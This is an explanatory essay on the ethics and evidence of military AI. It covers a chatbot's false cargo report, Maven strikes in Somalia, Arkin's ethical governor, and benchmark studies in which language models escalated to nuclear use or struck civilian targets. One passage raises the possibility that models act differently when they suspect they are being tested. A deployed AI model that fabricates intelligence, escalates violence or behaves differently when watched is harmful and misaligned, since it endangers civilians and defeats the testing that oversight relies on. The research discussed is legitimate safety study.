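*"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, and officers passed it on. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already flying when someone discovered the error.

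The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because it made a chatbot's guess look to officers like checked intelligence without adding any evidence. A reader who saw the raw answer might have asked how the chatbot knew what was in the hold.

It isn't clear who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at a special operations command, while Brittiney V writes only that someone looked into the report. The time officers had between receiving the report and launching the aircraft isn't public either. The account comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was.

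One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That claim is a guess about how China would have reacted, and governments have often settled confrontations at sea without fighting. Boarding would also have been less final than a missile strike, since the boarding party would presumably have found the cargo was harmless. But a firefight on deck could have killed people before anyone opened a container.

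Unlike the officers who watched for Soviet missiles, the people planning this operation were not facing an attack that would land within minutes. They could probably have followed the ship for a few more hours while someone checked the original intelligence. Under the threshold rule, they needed strong evidence before acting because waiting would have done little harm, but they came close to acting on one unchecked answer.

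A person stopped the operation in time, which supporters of human oversight can fairly count as a success. But nobody outside the military knows how many other AI-assisted reports contain errors, or how many of those errors are missed. Officials told CNN that parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards, which would make it hard even for the Pentagon to count the errors.

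### Maven in Somalia

Single cases cannot show whether AI makes civilian harm more or less common overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looks at American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. It draws on a book about Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reports that the military introduced the system at an airbase there in December 2017. Engineers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. An official who worked on the project told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

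Shabibi finds that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. The second claim is much easier to defend. The title of The Intercept's version of the article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes timing, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that AI caused the rise.

Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. The number of strikes also grew, from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019, by US Africa Command's count.

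A simple calculation shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Going from 35 strikes to 47 raises civilian deaths by 34% if each strike kills as many civilians as before. Now suppose that looser rules make each strike 50% more deadly to civilians, while Maven makes each one 20% less deadly. Multiplying the three effects gives

(47/35) × 1.5 × 0.8 ≈ 1.61

Civilian deaths rise by 61% even though Maven is saving lives. But they would rise by the same amount if Maven had no effect and looser rules made each strike 20% more deadly, since 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Someone who knows only the number of strikes and deaths can't tell these two cases apart, or rule out a third in which Maven makes things worse by finding more targets and so encouraging more strikes.

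Counting deaths per strike would correct for the growing number of strikes, but not for the looser rules. Monthly figures could help a little, because the rules changed nine months before the software arrived. The most useful evidence would be a list of the strikes that used Maven, which researchers could compare with similar strikes that didn't. The Pentagon has kept secret even the number of AI-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria.

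Shabibi also describes a case in which the software seems to have worked. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Barakat, who lost an arm, the vehicle was carrying him and two other farm workers home from an olive press. The other two died. The military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly found a vehicle that people might otherwise never have noticed, and people wrongly decided it was a threat.

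### Does precision protect civilians?

There is some good evidence that better technology protects civilians, though most of it concerns guided weapons rather than AI. In 1991, the US Air Force estimated that hitting a target the size of an aircraft shelter could take 9,000 bombs in the Second World War but only one laser-guided bomb in the Gulf War. The comparison overstates the difference, because laser-guided bombs could also miss. But the improvement was enormous, and fewer bombs falling in the wrong place means fewer deaths among people living nearby.

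Precise weapons don't protect people in a building that planners have chosen by mistake. According to the UN mission, American forces directed the missiles at the school building itself. Accuracy may even make commanders more willing to attack in towns, where a wrong choice of target is more dangerous.

The rules for air strikes can matter as much as the equipment. After NATO commanders in Afghanistan restricted strikes near homes, the UN's count of civilians killed by air attacks fell 52%, from 359 in 2009 to 171 in 2010. Meanwhile, the number of foreign troops grew, and their aircraft carried much the same weapons. This is also a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot prove that the rules alone caused the fall, but it suggests that looser rules could account for a large rise in Somalia.

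The clearest case for automation comes from defence. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where incoming rockets will land and normally fires only at those heading for populated areas. The Israeli military has put its success rate at about 90%. Some outside analysts have disputed that figure, but even a much lower rate would have saved lives in a country that has faced thousands of rockets. Iron Dome's task is easier than Lavender's or Maven's, because a rocket's path can be measured and nobody is on board. Deciding whether a man is a militant, or whether a building is still a barracks, depends on facts that a sensor can't measure directly and that may have changed since someone last checked.

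## Could a machine make the ethical judgement itself?

Most safeguards on these weapons depend on people, who may be rushed, tired or frightened when they decide. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to put a safeguard in the weapon itself. In the late 2000s, with US Army funding, his team designed this safeguard, called the *ethical governor*, and built a prototype that ran in a computer simulation.

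### How the ethical governor works

The governor is software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It can only block a proposed attack or change how the weapon carries it out. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

Programmers first translate the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement into logical statements. One prohibition, for example, applies if the weapon has identified its target and the target is near a cultural landmark. The legal rules stay in permanent memory, and changing them takes a special two-key permission. Commanders load the rules of engagement for each mission. When the weapon's control program proposes an attack, the governor works through five steps:

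1. It checks whether the weapon has identified the target with enough certainty. People set this threshold before the mission.
2. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies.
3. It also blocks the attack unless a rule of engagement positively requires one.
4. Starting with the most effective weapon, it looks for the release point that would cause the least harm, then checks whether that harm is acceptable for a target of that importance. If not, it tries a weaker weapon.
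5. It lets the attack go ahead, or blocks it and reports the reason to the operator.

In one simulation, a drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The control program proposes an attack. The drone has identified the convoy, no prohibition applies, and a rule requires it to engage enemy convoys. The governor selects a 500-pound guided bomb and tests release points. It rejects one because the blast would damage the hospital, and continues until it finds one that spares both buildings. It then permits the attack, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

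It does so because of a scale that rates targets from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies no civilian harm, a 2 justifies a low level, a 3 or 4 a medium level, and a 5 a high level. The convoy's rating was 2. If someone had rated it 1, the governor would have had to find a weapon that spared the taxi or block the attack.

The governor also never compared the bomb with the drone's four Hellfire missiles, because the bomb was already within the limit. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb endangers civilians up to 2,000 feet away and has a 90% chance of destroying the convoy. A Hellfire endangers civilians only within 20 feet but has a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. If the shots were independent, firing all four missiles would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander might well prefer the missiles, to reduce the risk to the people in the taxi.

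Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design and that researchers who hand in such projects get "little or no feedback".

### Fear, anger and error

Arkin's publisher, Routledge, says the first steps toward robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity" are within reach. Arkin doesn't claim that robots would be perfect. His claim is about conduct, and evidence could in principle settle it. Some critics, however, object to machines killing people no matter how well the machines behave.

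The philosopher Don Howard defends the claim in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. Soldiers commit crimes when they are afraid, exhausted or angry over the death of a friend, and a robot is none of these. A soldier who is unsure about a stranger may have to shoot first in self-defence, while a robot can wait. Arkin relied mainly on a 2006 study by the US Army's Surgeon General of troops in Iraq. Howard calls its figures for crimes that soldiers admitted, or saw and did not report, "staggering".

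The strength of this argument depends on why soldiers make unlawful attacks. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 attacks by soldiers are unlawful, six because of fear or anger and four because the soldiers mistake civilians for fighters. A machine would avoid the first six. It would make fewer unlawful attacks overall only if it mistook civilians for fighters fewer than 10 times in 1,000 attacks, or less than two and a half times as often as the soldiers. Nobody has good figures for either soldiers or machines.

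Some civilian deaths also result from policy. A calm machine given the Israeli army's reported limits on civilian deaths in Gaza would have applied them every time. Howard's robots hold fire when in doubt, but he admits that another army could program its robots to do the opposite.

Howard also discusses the worry that killing people through a screen dulls an operator's conscience. One of his students replied that, if so, the solution was to remove the operator. Howard accepts the logic but doubts the premise, because drone operators often watch a target and his family for hours and suffer high rates of post-traumatic stress. Watching a man's children for hours also gives an operator a reason to call off the attack, and a robot would lack that reason.

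### What the governor can't work out for itself

The most common objection is that machines cannot tell fighters from civilians. Howard replies that only research can settle this, and that the difficulty depends on the job. Brimstone, a British missile that can choose its own targets within a set area, may only need to tell tanks from cars, while a robot guarding a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions.

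He is right about tanks, but recognising surrender is harder. The governor is instructed to call friendly forces to take a prisoner if a target has surrendered or is wounded, but it depends on other software to recognise either. A man with raised hands may be giving up or signalling to someone behind him. A wounded fighter on the ground can look to a camera much like one lying in ambush. Arkin's team described accurate identification as a major assumption of their work and believed that engineers would eventually achieve it.

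Proportionality is difficult for a different reason. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so better sensors won't help. The governor compares them using its 1-to-5 scale, but people have already made the judgement by deciding how much a convoy matters and what counts as "low" harm. It also evaluates attacks one at a time. If 50 convoys each justify one civilian death, it will approve all 50 attacks without anyone asking whether the campaign is worth 50 lives. The scale does have an advantage over a commander's intuition, because other people can read it and argue about it before the mission.

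The governor also acts on its inputs whether or not they are accurate. Howard writes that a drone built to Arkin's design "simply would not have fired" at the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that American forces hit in 2015. He assumes that someone would have loaded the hospital's coordinates, or that the drone would have recognised a red cross on the roof. A governor using the outdated database behind the Minab strike would have had no prohibition to apply.

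Howard gives more weight to the objection that nobody can write a rule for every situation in war. He and his colleagues want to supplement Arkin's rules with neural networks that learn good moral habits from experience, much as children do. Arkin objects that the robot couldn't justify its choices and that nobody could predict what it would do. Howard answers that people are unpredictable too and mostly make up their justifications afterwards.

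That is a fair reply if we compare one robot with one soldier. But an army that copies a trained network into 10,000 weapons also copies the network's flaws, and an unusual scene could cause all of them to make the same mistake, which is unlikely to happen with 10,000 soldiers.

### Language models choosing targets

Large language models now come closest to Howard's idea, because they learn from examples and can discuss moral problems. Researchers have tested them mainly in war games. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of simulated countries. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

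*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted that design to study targeting. Six fictional countries, all run by the same model, fight an air war over 14 turns. On each turn, each country chooses up to three of 30 actions. These include five kinds of strike on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as railway stations, which serve both armies and civilians. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, ten times in each of three regions.

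| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |

The averages understate how badly some runs went. Gemini-2.5's civilian strikes all came from a sixth of its runs, which averaged more than five strikes each. For GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1, the runs with civilian strikes averaged about 4.5 and 5.2.

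Drinkall also gave each kind of civilian or dual-use strike a casualty figure based on three real attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average figure per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are too rough to predict real deaths, but the rise suggests that testing a model on a single decision could miss its worst behaviour.

The models did, however, tend to avoid civilian targets. A run contains up to 252 choices (6 × 14 × 3), and a model that used all of them and chose at random would have attacked civilian targets about 42 times. Even LLaMA-3.1 did so fewer than four times. Drinkall acknowledges that offering strikes as half of the options may have encouraged violence.

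*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 written scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Experts in military law wrote checklists, and three AI models used them to judge whether each recommended plan was lawful. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law 92.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5%, and three models small enough to run on a laptop between 31.0% and 38.5%. The small models matter because a drone with a jammed radio link can't use a model running in a data centre. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total.

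The top scores are less certain than they look. The three judges, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, were also among the models tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, each judge disagreed with human experts between 7% and 15% of the time, about as often as the judges found that Claude Opus 4.6 broke the law. A majority vote should have removed some of these errors, but not those the judges shared.

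Refusals were a poor guide to legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6, but had a lower compliance score. The three large commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. No model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, though those scenarios were just as violent.

Li and colleagues also tested the models on incomplete and conflicting information. Removing 40% of the information lowered Claude Opus 4.6's decision-quality score from 0.84 to 0.74, and replacing the same share with conflicting reports lowered it to 0.48. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the other, whereas the officers of June 1980 treated such a disagreement as a sign of error.

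### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they would do. Each side then chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

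Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more violent one.

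The rules of the game help explain these results. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. None of the ways to win or lose depended on how many civilians died. Escalation was therefore a good strategy for a model playing only to win.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios as multiple-choice questions, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose threats more often, and the share of answers that either threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23%.

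Part of the difference is that Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98³¹). For 95% of games to include it, the chance would have to be about 9% per move. The remaining difference may come from the scoring, the deadlines and a rival that was also escalating.

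Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. On the crisis questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24%, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An adviser who consulted the model only once would not know that it might have given a very different answer.

### What the tests can't tell us

None of these four recent tests compared the models' decisions with those of people in the same scenarios, so they cannot show whether machines would behave better than soldiers. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found the models significantly more aggressive, according to Payne, but newer models have since replaced those models.

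Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. A crisis between "State Alpha" and "State Beta" looks like a game, and a model that treats it as one might use nuclear weapons more freely than it would in a real war. A model that recognises a safety test might instead act more cautiously than it would in real use. Researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether either has happened.

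The tests also supply the facts in words. When a scenario mentions a hospital, the system being tested does not have to find it in a blurred image, which is the hardest part of the weapon's job. Suppose a weapon's software recognised protected buildings 80% of the time and then applied the law correctly 92% of the time. If the two kinds of error were independent, it would get both steps right in about 74% of cases (0.80 × 0.92).

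### More for reviewers to examine

Explicit ethical reasoning could still make weapons safer, and an army might reasonably want either of two safeguards that use it. One is a governor that can block or modify attacks but cannot start them. The other is to have models reason in writing before they answer, which Li and colleagues found raised legal compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average.

Neither would remove the need for review, because people would still have made the moral choices somewhere in the system. Reviewers of a governor would need to examine its rules, its scale of acceptable harm and its list of protected sites, and find out who can override it. They would also need to consider whether commanders who trust the governor will send the weapon into towns where they would not otherwise use it.

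A language model is harder to review because it has no readable scale of acceptable harm. Reviewers would have to judge it by its behaviour over many runs, in the exact form that the military plans to use, because small changes can greatly affect the results. When Li and colleagues compressed one of the small models to make it run faster, without retraining it, its legal compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Even Howard, who hopes that machines can learn something like virtue, wants weapons to pass realistic trials and states to certify that the weapons comply with the law.

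## Is it wrong to delegate killing to an accurate machine?

If an autonomous weapon wrongly attacked civilians no more often than a good soldier does, many objections to such weapons would lose their force, because they are about mistakes. The International Committee of the Red Cross separates these from objections that would remain however good the technology became, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Philosophers have mostly debated two that might remain. One is that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the machine's wrongful killings, since even a weapon as accurate as a soldier would commit some. The other is that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates human dignity, even when the target is lawful.

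### Who answers for a machine's war crime?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has calculated, perhaps, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge instead. The argument runs as follows:

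1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough to choose targets for its own reasons, its programmers cannot fairly answer for those choices.
3. The commander who sends it cannot either.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow defends the opening premise as a matter of respect. He argues that an army treats people "like vermin" if it kills them and no one answers for it, and that their relatives deserve to know who was responsible and why. Accidents will always leave some deaths unexplained, but Sparrow objects to weapons that make such deaths typical.

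The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyers accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also do things its programmers could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their grown children do. An officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that today's autonomous weapons are similar enough to artillery for the same rule to apply. But the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine what it does.

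Blaming the machine would make sense only if we could punish it. Destroying it would count as punishment only if it could suffer in a way that moved us as a person's suffering does. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

This argument applies even if the machine is more accurate. Sparrow points out that a child assassin might be more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child is too young to be blamed and the adults who send the child do not fully control what the child does.

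### Known risks, shared blame and payment without fault

The most direct reply is that commanders know the weapon is unpredictable when they send it. Leveringhaus (2022) argues in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that they choose to impose this risk on everyone in the area, so it is odd to excuse them when the harm occurs. Suppose a weapon makes one wrongful attack in 1,000. An officer who orders 1,000 attacks cannot know which, if any, will be wrongful, but the chance of at least one is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

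In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use Sparrow's own comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the killings they committed. Giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it makes the giver responsible.

This reply is weaker when everyone has been careful. In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Smith (2022) describes cases in which everyone takes reasonable steps to foresee failures and the weapon still carries out an unlawful attack. According to *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023), Smith's solution is to treat responsibility for the outcome as collective. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*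 similarly looks for responsibility across the whole military chain of command.

Simpson and Müller use a bridge to explain how to divide the blame. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is. If the legal standard was too lax, the public authorities are. But if the bridge met a reasonable standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame. With weapons, regulators would set the acceptable error rate, engineers would meet it, and commanders would stay within the limits of use. Simpson and Müller accept that if they all did so and the weapon still killed one civilian for every 100 fighters, there might be nobody to blame.

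They think such deaths can be permissible if the weapon puts enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows. They also care about who bears the risk. In one of their examples, each of 20 million people starts with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all | 40 |
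| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Protecting most people by putting a few at greater risk saves nine more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Protecting half the people completely is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller compare this second policy to using an accurate autonomous weapon, which removes the risk to one side's soldiers and reduces the risk to the other side's civilians.

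That comparison holds only if no group of civilians ends up worse off. A weapon could be safer on average but more dangerous for farmers whose tools look like rifles. A lower error rate also may not reduce civilian deaths if commanders respond by ordering many more attacks.

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that the holder of a prestigious office agree beforehand, as a condition of the post, to accept responsibility for the machine's actions. This answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness to officers, since the person has consented. But consent doesn't make that person guilty of a decision that somebody else, or nobody, made.

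States can compensate victims even when no official is at fault. Leveringhaus cites Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and was later charged with murdering 17 civilians. The United States compensated the families even though Bales had acted outside the chain of command. Simpson and Müller note that the law can also make someone liable for every failure of a product without blaming them. Money alone would not give relatives the explanation that Sparrow thinks they deserve, but a duty to investigate and publish the results could. The Minab school strike suggests that holding people to account in practice may be a larger problem than identifying who could be responsible. Several people and offices could answer for that strike, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

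Together, these replies show that people can usually answer for a weapon whose error rate they know. The replies give much less reason to think that anyone can answer for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can estimate, although using such a weapon at all may be reckless.

### "Morality and mortality"

In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked the Human Rights Council for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. He said that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life, according to JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reports that he also said "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" and that taking any life requires at least some deliberation.

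In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues that we have a duty not to let a machine start a lethal attack unless a person has judged that attack to be morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". Accuracy doesn't fulfill this duty, because a machine can correctly identify an enemy soldier without anyone having considered whether that soldier should die.

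Leveringhaus replies that a mortar shell doesn't reflect on the lives it takes either. A gunner fires at an enemy position, and anyone nearby may die. We rarely say that this violates their dignity. The person who programs an autonomous weapon to attack enemy soldiers has made the same kind of decision as the gunner, and the machine only determines which soldier it hits. Human combatants don't always reflect on the lives they take. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on coordinates others had given them, and never saw the people below.

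The comparison with mines, which don't weigh their victims' lives either, supports Heyns and Asaro. Many states have agreed not to use anti-personnel mines, and Sparrow thinks these mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. A gunner chooses when and where to fire and can find out who is there, whereas someone who lays a mine decides neither when it will explode nor who will be hit. By this measure, a drone that attacks a trench two minutes after launch is more like a shell. One that searches a district all day for armed men is more like a mine, although an accurate drone would spare the children who walk past.

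Leveringhaus rejects the dignity argument but thinks a machine would still lack something valuable, the ability to refuse to kill. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy they could lawfully kill, out of pity or mercy. Suppose soldiers meet 100 enemy fighters whom they may lawfully attack, and spare ten. A perfectly accurate machine would attack all 100, and the ten additional attacks would not count as errors. However, the ten fighters the soldiers spared might go on to kill others. Leveringhaus concludes only that the weapon's humanitarian benefits must be large enough to justify losing the ability to refuse.

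*Crimes of Dispassion* is more pessimistic, arguing that autonomous killing also dehumanises the people who use the weapons, because routine and official approval wear down their moral restraint. This challenges Arkin's hope that robots could fight more humanely than soldiers. The effect would come from the organisation around the weapon, so better target recognition would not prevent it. Armies could study whether it would be worse than the effect of existing long-range weapons.

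### Is revulsion evidence?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in 2019 that machines with the power to kill without human involvement were "morally repugnant". Philosophers disagree about how much such a reaction proves.

Those who treat revulsion as evidence point out that moral reasoning has to start from some judgments. Most people are surer that torturing a child is wrong than they are of any theory that explains why, and would give up a theory that allowed it. In a 1997 essay against human cloning, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that repugnance can express a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. If so, revulsion at machines that kill counts against them even before anyone has found the reason for it.

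Leveringhaus calls "yuck" reactions notoriously unreliable, because people recoil from harmless things and accept harmful ones. Many people were once disgusted by interracial marriage. Revulsion is better evidence if it persists as people learn more and responds to something that matters morally. Leveringhaus uses intuition in roughly this way, starting from the sense that something is missing when a machine kills and then proposing that it is the chance of mercy.

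Revulsion at autonomous weapons may also deserve weight even if it isn't evidence that they are wrong, because ignoring people's deepest reactions may be disrespectful to them. Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, finds that this argument gives some reason against the weapons, but a fairly weak one that more direct concerns for people's dignity often override. That could plausibly happen with a weapon that saved many civilians.

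### When a person approves the machine's account

With early-warning systems, a person gives the order to launch, but Sparrow saw that this isn't enough to answer the two arguments. A fighter pilot, for example, may rely on a computer that labels each object as friend or foe. If a label is wrong, it is unclear how far we can blame the pilot for acting on it.

The same applies to a president with two minutes of confirmed warning. The president can always choose not to launch, but may have no account of what is happening other than the warning. A president who launched on a false warning would have caused the harm but might not have understood enough to deserve the blame.

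The reply about known risks still applies. Successive governments have kept launch on warning as an option, knowing that warnings can be false. They can be held responsible for that policy even if a particular president could not have recognized a false warning. Compensation is a much worse remedy here, because a nuclear war might leave no government able to pay it.

The dignity argument changes more for the warning system, which doesn't choose any victims because planners have prepared the targets in advance. But Heyns's demand for deliberation is hard to meet if a leader has two minutes to consider an order that could kill millions. The comparison with a mortar shell doesn't answer this complaint, which is about the person's lack of time to think, not the machine's lack of a mind. The complaint would apply equally to a warning network without AI.

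### An experiment on feeling responsible

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how an overseer's sense of responsibility changes when a machine narrows the choices. They had 274 people watch ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the participant's group. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever the participant chose. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they were responsible.

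People with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and felt they had done less to cause it. They had also decided faster and more accurately in the earlier rounds. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference to accuracy or felt responsibility. The software therefore improved decisions only when it left people no real choice. Those with one option could reject it, but did so only about 3% of the time.

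The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the AI's developer. The abstract reports no difference for the AI system either, but the detailed results show a difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

In the last round, people with two or more options felt more responsible for a crash that none of their options could have prevented. A second button seems to have made them feel responsible without giving them any control over the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices", which could make an overseer a convenient person to blame.

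The participants were ordinary people using a simulation in which no one could get hurt, so officers might react differently. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. People with only one option may have judged their responsibility correctly.

### What people in nine countries think

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between January and March 2026. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). On another seven-point scale, they rated how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table shows the average ratings for that statement and for two of the six uses.

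| Country | Machines should never decide alone | AI analyses satellite images to find supply routes | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.33 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.19 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.08 | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 5.04 | 4.22 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.30 | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 5.22 | 4.31 |
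| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.40 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.49 | 5.50 | 4.98 |

The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. On average, people mildly approved of a machine that seems to decide alone, even though they had strongly agreed that machines should never do so.

The two results may be consistent. The system is defensive, "enemy units" might mean vehicles, and some people may think that whoever switches it on is in control. The averages also cover different people. In France, 904 people rated the statement but only 674 rated the defence system. Across the survey, people with stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to rate none of the six uses, so true support may be lower than it looks.

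Belief in AI's benefits to society was the best predictor of average support for the six uses. Each additional point on the belief scale was associated with 0.45 more points of support. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to average support, though it predicted lower support for the autonomous defence system. These correlations cannot show what caused people's views.

A survey can't show whether a weapon is right or wrong, because majorities have approved of terrible things, but it can test claims about what the public feels. This one provides little evidence that people everywhere are revolted by autonomous weapons. Public support fell when a use was lethal, and fell furthest when no person was involved. Both features matter morally, so people's unease is harder to dismiss as squeamishness about robots.

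The survey by Jungherr and colleagues also left out countries in active conflict, such as Ukraine, where many of the people with most at stake live. Simpson and Müller's test is whether civilians who face the risk could reasonably accept it, and approval from people who live far from the fighting does not show whether they could.

### A ban or conditions of use

If the machine is as accurate as a soldier, only some of these arguments support a ban. Asaro's supports banning any weapon that starts a lethal attack without a person judging that attack. Sparrow's supports banning only weapons so autonomous that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do, which by Sparrow's account did not include the weapons of 2007. Neither argument justifies banning a ship's gun that fires only at unmanned missiles. Heyns calls for a moratorium, which could lead to either a ban or rules.

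The other arguments support conditions on the use of these weapons. Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, rejects an absolute ban and proposes that a weapon in a just war respects dignity if it acts as a responsible soldier would. It must attack only when militarily necessary, distinguish fighters from civilians, never target civilians, and minimize incidental harm to them. Heyns could object that a machine might do all this without reflecting on anything. Simpson and Müller would add their two tests of risk, and Leveringhaus would require a large humanitarian gain.

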